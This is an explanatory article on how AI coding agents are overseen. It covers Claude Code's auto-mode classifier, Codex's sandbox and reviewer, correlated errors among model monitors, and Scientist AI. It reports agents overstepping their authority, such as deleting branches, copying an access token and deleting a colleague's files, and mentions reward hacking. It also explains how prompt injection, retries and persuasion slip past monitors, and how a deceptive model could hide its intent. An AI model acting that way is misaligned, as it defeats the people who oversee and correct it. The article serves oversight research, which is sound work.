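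Anthropic keeps a log of times when its staff's agents went too far. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are parallel versions of a project, from a server. Another copied an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a production database. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, each agent was trying to help but took initiative the user had not intended.

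### Why approving every command broke down

Claude Code originally required the user's approval for every file change and command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes. This gives the agent very little authority, but a programmer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. In March 2026, users approved 93% of these requests. By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

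If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic therefore compares single commands with plans, in which the agent sets out how it would do a whole task. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows they are willing to object to an agent. The comparison is loose, though, because people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

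The ways users avoided the permission prompts are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is close to allowing everything, because the agent can write a program to do whatever a command could do.

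OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with the word "python", and that one person's settings always let the agent start another copy of itself with no restrictions. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) summarises a survey of 203 users, in which 61% of those who carefully reviewed most of their agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

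A strict rule therefore left many sessions with no check. The F-16's engineers had similarly feared that pilots would switch off a system that interrupted them too often.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most of these requests with three kinds of treatment.

| Action | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching | Opening a file | It runs |
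| Editing files inside the project | Rewriting a function | It runs |
| Nearly everything else | Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project | A classifier allows or blocks it |

Edits inside the project run without review because programmers normally keep a project under version control, which lets them inspect and reverse every change. This is graduated autonomy based mainly on reversibility, the criterion Ghanem ranked first. Users can still allow particular commands in advance, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let an agent run any program it writes.

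The scheme has gained exceptions since then. Some files inside a project can change the agent's own permissions or run automatically later, so edits to them now go to the classifier. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. If the agent tries to delete something like the user's whole home folder, Claude Code generally asks the user and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

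### Two stages and the errors they make

The classifier is a language model separate from the agent, and it works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If the first answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer replaces the first.

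Anthropic tested both stages in March on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false positives but more than doubles false negatives. Suppose ten actions in every 10,000 are dangerous. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one dangerous one. Both stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and miss between one and two dangerous ones. By the review rule, the second stage is worth having if missing one more dangerous action does less harm than blocking about 800 harmless ones. That is probably true for most programming, but may not be for a system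 that controls payments.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out harm that nobody noticed, because it includes only cases that an employee had refused or that someone flagged afterwards.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

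### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so the classifier has to judge the commands without them. In trying to finish a task, an agent may describe a deletion as safe because "the user implicitly approved it earlier", and that explanation might lead the classifier to approve the deletion.

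Anthropic also removes the results of commands, such as the contents of files and web pages, from the classifier's input. These results can contain a prompt injection, which is text an attacker planted to give the agent new instructions. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent follows it. The classifier never receives the page and only has to detect that the user didn't ask for the passwords to be sent there. A separate program scans incoming text for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

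When Anthropic tested giving the classifier everything, it did worse on the overeager cases, perhaps because the agent's account of its actions influenced it. When the classifier received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly requested.

This arrangement leaves the classifier short of facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up, or whether the job belongs to a colleague. Anthropic accepted this limitation but has since begun supplying some facts separately. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier. It also checks whether code is about to go to a public or private destination. These facts don't come through the agent, so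 they work like a separate sensor for the monitor.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. A false positive therefore usually causes one retry rather than halting the session, so blocking on suspicion causes little disruption.

But each retry also gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If it misses 17% of dangerous commands, and an agent tries three versions of one, at least one version gets through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³), assuming the misses are unrelated. They are probably related, since similar commands would tend to get similar answers, but retries still need a limit. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the program goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action, just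 as a reactor that shuts down automatically needs a person to restart it.

If the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. This arrangement is weaker when nobody is available to ask. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached the limit on blocked actions. According to the current documentation, it now blocks the action but lets the agent keep working, so nobody has to find out why the agent kept proposing actions the classifier refused.

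### OpenAI's sandbox and reviewer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. Codex can read files, edit the project and run routine commands, but by default it can't use the network or write files outside the project. It has to ask for approval to do more. Auto-review, released in April 2026, sends those requests to a second Codex agent whose only job is to approve or deny them.

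Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

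The sandbox and the reviewer protect in different ways. The operating system blocks any command that tries to write outside the permitted folders, however good the agent's reasons sound, so nobody has to judge whether the command is dangerous. The reviewer does have to judge, and it can be wrong, but it handles only 7% of the actions. The weakness is that the reviewer never receives actions that stay inside the sandbox, even ones that ruin the project.

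The reviewer is a separate agent because OpenAI trains the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat approval requests as obstacles. But both are language models from the same company, so the reviewer may make some of the same errors as the main agent.

OpenAI gives its reviewer more information than Anthropic does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and command results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up itself. The reviewer can therefore check who owns a file before approving its deletion, but it is also more exposed to persuasion and planted text.

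In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of actions resulting from three serious kinds of prompt injection, or 90.2% when the tests included other kinds, such as deleting or tampering with data. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from real cases, which can be harder to recognise than invented ones, so these results don't necessarily show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved.

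OpenAI combines these two parts with other controls. Its own staff use Codex with a list of permitted websites, rules that allow or forbid particular commands, and logs that its security team can examine (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can't override the rules that administrators set.

Sandboxes can also make agents less successful and more expensive to run. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, with and without the kind of restrictions a security-conscious company might impose. Under the strictest policy, the agents' success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by between 16% and 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy prohibited. These restrictions were tighter than Codex's usual sandbox, and there was no reviewer to grant exceptions. A reviewer lets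 a company keep a tight sandbox while losing less useful work.

### People and the classifier judging the same commands

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared its classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

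The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic's published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same ones. Requiring a similar tester to approve every command the classifier allowed would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89% to just under 90%.

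Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but not why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates also come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the quickest to approve from the start.

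The artificial setting probably made people look worse in one respect, because testers working on a stranger's test project had nothing to lose and little reason to study each command. A developer connected to a company's customer database would lose a great deal by approving the wrong one. Developers also know their projects, so they may recognise that a harmless-looking folder contains the only copy of something.

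In other respects, the study may overstate how well both people and the classifier perform. The commands were clearly dangerous, while many real mistakes involve ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. Real users also see permission requests for months and know that nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic published no false positive rate for this study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false positive rate from March suggests that the classifier didn't simply block everything, but that rate came from a different test and an earlier version.

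The study is strong evidence that routine clicking gives very little protection, but much weaker evidence about a developer who carefully reviews a few important actions.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only those from customers who had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Severity 7 or above includes deleting records from a production database. Harm that severe, which the user hadn't explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level tested.

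This comparison is more realistic than the tester study but lacks its random element. Users chose their own mode, and someone about to work on a production database may well have chosen manual approval because the work was risky. If so, riskier work could account for more of the harm in manual sessions.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, 10 of them harmful, and the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the comparison can't rule it out. The comparison still makes it less likely that auto mode is much more dangerous than manual approval as people actually use it.

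### Attacks through planted text

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

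These figures reflect the agents more than their reviewers. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded on average only 0.09% of the time even with no permission checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Codex's rate was 19.03% with full access, and Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The programmer and commentator Simon Willison responded that he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result (Willison (2026)).

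Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first. After Anthropic gave it more information about the project it was protecting, the miss rate fell to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never received.

### Requests that leave the rules unstated

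The classifier did far worse on ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in spring 2026 on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each request made the goal clear but left something open, such as which files the agent could delete. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond the user's authority.

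One reason was that the classifier never received file edits inside the project, which made up 37% of the actions. The agent often made such edits when the command it expected to use wasn't available. If a file lists which stored items exist, deleting a line from it can have the same effect as running the delete command. In tasks that involved clearing out stored files, auto mode missed 93% of the unauthorised actions. Anthropic had sorted actions by type because it assumed that edits in the project folder are easy to undo, but an edit's risk depends on how it affects everything that relies on the file.

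Even among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) then investigated the cause in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In November, they reported that the reviewers in newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and in Qwen Code, a coding agent built on the Chinese Qwen models, approved between 54% and 93% of actions that went beyond the user's authority. The reviewers blocked these actions no more often than authorised ones, so there was no good evidence that they could tell the two apart.

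In 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range, and the agent included a colleague's files. According to the benchmark's answers, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the reviewer this.

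Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch, and gave the reviewers the same recorded actions again. The table shows the results, with misses counted across all 143 unauthorised actions.

| Agent | Unauthorised actions approved: before | After | Authorised actions blocked: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
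| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The samples are small, with only 24 unauthorised actions for Claude Code, and the reviewers are inconsistent. Of those 24 actions, the reviewer missed 13 in one run, 10 in another and 16 in a third. But an improvement this large in all three products is unlikely to be due to chance.

Stating the rule helped the agents even more than it helped their reviewers. When the agents repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an unauthorised action. Claude Code reached the correct final result on 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex on 99%, up from 34%.

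Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex and Qwen Code did no better with one. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and the program blocks any action that gets no verdict. Needless blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

More information helped only once the rule was clear. In a common test, reviewers given the added sentence but not the results of earlier commands still missed 60% of wrongly cancelled jobs, because the command showed only a job number. With those results, they missed 4%. This supports OpenAI's choice to show its reviewer the results of earlier commands. However, Anthropic removed those results mainly because of the risk of planted text, which the test did not include.

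Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it correctly gave 30 medium-risk actions a low authorisation rating but still approved 16 of them, usually citing their limited or reversible effects. This misapplies graduated autonomy, because low risk can justify acting without a review but doesn't give anyone permission to delete a colleague's files.

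People can disagree about how much to blame the reviewers for breaking rules that nobody had stated. Under Anthropic's own instructions, whatever the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user agrees, so its classifier should have blocked many of these actions. But neither test measured how people would have done. A user who knows which files belong to a colleague could catch the mistake, but only by reading the request.

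The extra sentences also came from the benchmark's answers, so they were complete and correct, whereas real users will forget some restrictions. Auto mode treats a stated limit such as "don't push" as a reason to block, but the limit can disappear when the program condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must hold. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) likewise describes written instructions to an agent as preferences and permission rules as controls.

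### Current defaults and the place left for people

Both companies warn against relying on the reviewer alone. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. They add that Auto-review doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

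Anthropic's advice is hard to reconcile with a study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if people review few actions and know why each one matters. A company can require a person's approval before every release to customers, even in auto mode, and let the classifier handle the rest. Users could also spend more of their effort reviewing plans, which they already reject often enough to suggest that they read them.

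The two companies have chosen different defaults. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Current versions do the same on every plan when someone is working in a terminal or VS Code. Exceptions include organisations with special settings for American health-privacy law and unattended runs, which start in manual mode. In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps. Codex starts with its sandbox on and the user as reviewer, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Auto-review is optional.

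In March, Anthropic described auto mode as an improvement for people who skip all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve every action carefully. Its argument for making auto mode the default is that few users are that careful. The change adds a check for people who would have clicked through every request, but careful users have to switch back to manual mode or write rules to keep the old protection. Users who had turned the prompts off may gain nothing, because the new default doesn't replace their setting unless they agree.

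## Whether one AI model can reliably watch another

The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex come from the same companies as the agents they check, and even rival companies' models are trained on much of the same public text. A monitor may therefore approve a dangerous action because it shares the misconception that led the agent to take it. Researchers have measured how much models' mistakes overlap, mostly by giving them questions with known answers, which are much easier to collect than dangerous actions.

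### How often models make the same mistakes

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions, answered by 71 models, pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

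Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers seem plausible to everyone. But it makes little difference to safety whether two models share an unusual flaw or both choose a plausible wrong answer, because the monitor misses the danger in either case.

After adjusting for accuracy and other characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, but only by two to seven percentage points. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies built them.

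Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what this overlap does when one model judges another. They measured similarity as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than chance predicts, and higher scores mean that their mistakes overlap more. Nine models then marked the written answers of 39 others as right or wrong, without an answer key.

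Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same test (51% against 41%). Across 130 models, more capable models also tended to be more similar to one another. The researchers caution that they have shown only a correlation between similarity and higher marks.

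Kim and colleagues give a plausible mechanism. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own view, so it accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. A monitor could similarly approve a dangerous action because it would have done the same.

### Adding more judges

An obvious remedy is to ask several models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

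*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth no more than 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. When Kohli simulated independent judges with the same individual error rates, their majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine actual judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli took the right answer to be the majority view of 100 people, who often disagree about the sentences being judged.

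Legal questions have clearer answers, and voting did worse there. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *SynthAVE* (2026), however, reports that a panel of 21 judges of product data beat every individual judge, even though the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

Majority voting is also a poor rule for a safety monitor. At least one of the 15 models correctly answered 98.4% of the Colombian questions, which suggests that blocking an action whenever any model objects would catch more harmful actions than a majority vote would. It would also produce more false positives. If nine monitors each blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of one another, together they would block about 3.5%.

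Combining models has a limit even under that rule, because sometimes every model fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that this almost never happened on multiple-choice questions but did happen on open-ended mathematics and coding. On those open-ended tasks, every model failed at 2.5 to 8.3 times the rate implied by the correlations between pairs of models. A coding agent's work is open-ended, so multiple-choice tests may make a panel of monitors look safer than it is.

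The amount of overlap also depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares AI forecasts on 568 questions and finds that the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model correlate at 0.74. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. But on 62 other tasks, with a different measure of error, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) finds a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. A company that picks a monitor from another developer therefore can't assume that the two models will fail independently, and has to test the pair on the work they will do.

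### What shared errors cost

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept the same one at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

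Suppose an agent mistakes 10% of dangerous actions for safe ones, and its monitor mistakes 5%. The table shows how many of 10,000 dangerous actions would get past both.

| Correlation of errors | Dangerous actions that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.26 | 220 |
| 0.36 | 285 |
| 0.69, the highest possible | 500 |

The agent makes 1,000 mistakes in each case. If the monitor's errors are independent of the agent's, it catches 95% of these mistakes. With a correlation of 0.36, it catches only about 71%, although its own error rate is still 5%. At the highest possible correlation, it catches half.

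The two middle rows use averages from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 models on five sets of true and false claims. With one of their methods, errors correlated at 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. In this example, pairing models from different families would therefore let through about a quarter fewer dangerous actions. The benefit was much smaller in their own data, where two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With a second method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Their models made more mistakes than those in the example, so much of the overlap came from the first term, which changing the family doesn't reduce.

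A more accurate monitor may therefore help more than one that differs more from the agent. If the monitor's error rate in the example fell from 5% to 2.5% and the correlation stayed at 0.36, about 194 actions would get through instead of 285. Better detection hardly helped in the earlier example of a broken sensor because a monitor can't detect a danger that its sensor doesn't register, however skilled it is. Here it can help because a better model may no longer share the misconception. But better models also tend to share more of their remaining errors. If the agent shared all of the errors that the better monitor still made, 250 actions would get through, and more than half of the improvement would be lost.

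A company can measure any of this only if it knows the right answers, and in daily use it usually doesn't. Gorbett and colleagues' partial solution is to ask both models about a claim and its opposite. If both accept that a file is in use and also that it isn't, they share an error, and nobody has to check the file to know that. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false, but the method could prove an error in only 2% to 11%. It can't detect a mistake that both models make consistently.

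### Whether models favour their own work

A monitor may also be lenient because it is judging itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same actions both in a new conversation and as a follow-up in the conversation where the model had apparently just taken the action.

Models tended to rate actions as safer and more correct in the follow-up than in a new conversation. In one setting, the follow-up made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that resulted from planted instructions. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 in the follow-up. The bias came mainly from the layout of the conversation, and telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

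Developers can avoid this problem fairly easily by sending each action to the monitor in a new conversation. Noticing it is harder, because the bias was weak or absent in many tests where a model rated another model's actions. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of examples may therefore conclude that it works well. The tasks in these tests were short and simple, so it is uncertain how large the bias would be in an agent that has worked for hours.

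Earlier studies reported that models prefer their own answers even when another model's is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four of these studies with an extra control. Where a judge had preferred its own wrong answer, they replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge still preferred the wrong answer, authorship couldn't be the reason for its preference.

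They estimated that the judge's uncertainty explained about 90% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, and on one dataset a small Gemma model still favoured its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found no such effect in a different task, where a judge did no better with text from its own model than a judge from another family did.

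These results count against the idea that a judge favors answers because they are its own, but they are only partly reassuring for monitoring. If a judge is uncertain about the questions it gets wrong itself, it is least useful when an agent built on the same model makes a mistake. Replacing the judge with an equally weak one from another company might not help.

### Scientist AI

Another approach is to build a monitor that has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose such a system, called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They intend it to help human scientists, support research on safer AI and act as a guardrail for AI agents.

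A model used as a guardrail would estimate the chance that each action an agent proposed would cause a specified harm. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the action would not go ahead. The agent could be an ordinary model that nobody fully trusts, like the main controller in the Simplex architecture.

Bengio and colleagues want to keep the system free of goals partly through its training. The training objective would not depend on what happens in the world after the system answers, so training would not reward it for steering events. They also suggest restricting the system to hypothetical questions, such as what would happen if nobody received its answer. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes the bank fail. If the question assumes that nobody hears the forecast, causing a run can't make the forecast more accurate.

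This design addresses the bias that comes from rewarding a system for finishing tasks. A separate reviewer like OpenAI's also reduces that bias, but the company that makes the reviewer still rewards finishing tasks in its other training.

### A mathematical bound on harm

The proposal is related to a theorem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), which Bengio co-wrote, about how averaging across theories can hide a serious risk. Suppose a predictor assigns a 99.9% probability to theories in which an action is harmless, and 0.1% to a theory in which it has a 90% chance of causing harm. The average risk is 0.09%, so a monitor with a 1% threshold would approve the action, even though the real risk is 90% if the less probable theory is true.

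A cautious predictor instead uses the highest risk estimate from any reasonably plausible theory. The theorem shows how implausible a theory must be before the predictor can safely ignore it.

The predictor starts with a list of theories and a prior probability for each. As data arrive, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well. Unlucky data can lower the probability of the true theory, but seldom by much. If the true theory's prior is *P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its updated probability never falls below δ*P*.

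The reason resembles a fact about gambling. In a game that is fair or worse, a gambler who never borrows has at most a 5% chance of ever turning £1 into £20. When the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's probability behaves like the gambler's money. It starts at 1/*P* and has at most a 5% chance of ever becoming 20 times as large.

If the predictor keeps every theory with a probability of at least δ*P*, the true theory will almost certainly be among them. If it is, the highest risk that any of these theories gives is an upper bound on the true risk. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%. The predictor must then keep every theory with a probability of at least 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The unpopular theory above has a probability of one in 1,000, so the predictor keeps it, the bound is 90%, and the monitor blocks the action.

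The guarantee depends on strong assumptions:

- The true theory, or one that makes the same predictions, is on the list from the start.
- The predictor updates every probability exactly.
- Somebody has defined harm precisely enough for each theory to predict it.
- The cutoff is low enough, although nobody knows the true theory's prior, because nobody knows which theory is true.

The last assumption creates a dilemma, because a very low cutoff is safer but keeps more theories, and any one of them can block an action. Among millions of odd theories, some will predict disaster from almost any action, so a monitor that kept them all would block nearly everything.

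The second assumption is the furthest from practice. No computer can list every theory of how a company's network or a hospital works, let alone update them all exactly. A real Scientist AI would use a neural network to approximate the calculation, and the theorem doesn't limit the error in that approximation. Searching for the plausible theory that predicts the most harm is also hard.

### Objections to Scientist AI

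The measurements of shared errors suggest that a Scientist AI, even without goals, could share the misconceptions of the agents it checked, because it would learn from much of the same data. Its defenders can reply that ordinary models are often confidently wrong, while a predictor that keeps several theories would report doubt when the theories disagree. This is an advantage if one of those theories is right, but if the data lead to the same error in all of them, the predictor will be as confident as the agent.

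A second objection is that someone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out each answer. This is a serious worry for a system that answers any question, but less so for a guardrail that answers only one kind, provided its owner controls who can ask.

The predictor also has to be fast and cheap enough to check every action. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power should bring its estimates closer to the exact Bayesian answer and so make it safer. But companies would have to use that power on a system that produces no work, and a competitor could do without it. They may be more willing to pay for it where a single mistake is very expensive.

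Like other limits on single actions, the guardrail's threshold would let small risks add up. An agent that took 10,000 actions, each with just under a one in 100,000 chance of harm, would have nearly a 10% chance of causing harm. The guardrail would therefore also need a limit on total risk.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. The evidence on shared errors since then comes from ordinary language models, so it can't show how a Scientist AI would perform. But it suggests that the developers should test whether the predictor catches the mistakes of the agents it is meant to check, because it could forecast well in general and still miss them.

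### What to show the monitor

A monitor can judge only the information it receives. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now commonly use a language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that many models produce while working out what to do. A third source of information is the agent's internal activity, the numbers its model computes between receiving text and producing more.

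| What the monitor receives | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and their results | Evidence of what the agent did, from any model | The purpose of an ambiguous action |
| Written reasoning | Sometimes a warning before the agent acts | Anything the model works out without writing it down |
| Internal activity | Signals that never appear in the text | Easy interpretation, and access for most outsiders |

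*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a finding by Arike and colleagues that monitors often do better when they receive less information, as Anthropic's classifier did on overeager actions. But leaving out facts can also hurt, as it did when reviewers had to judge cancelled jobs by their numbers alone. It seems sensible to give the monitor facts from an independent source and less of the agent's own argument for its action.

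A model's written reasoning can give a monitor facts, but it may also persuade the monitor. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that developers should monitor this reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, alongside other methods. They warned that the ability to do so might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

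Later evidence supports the warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can reason better without writing anything down. It predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

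Monitoring a model's internal activity could fill part of the gap. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that looks for a particular pattern in the model's internal numbers. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the American AI company Goodfire, describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Goodfire reports that the probes are efficient enough to work in real time.

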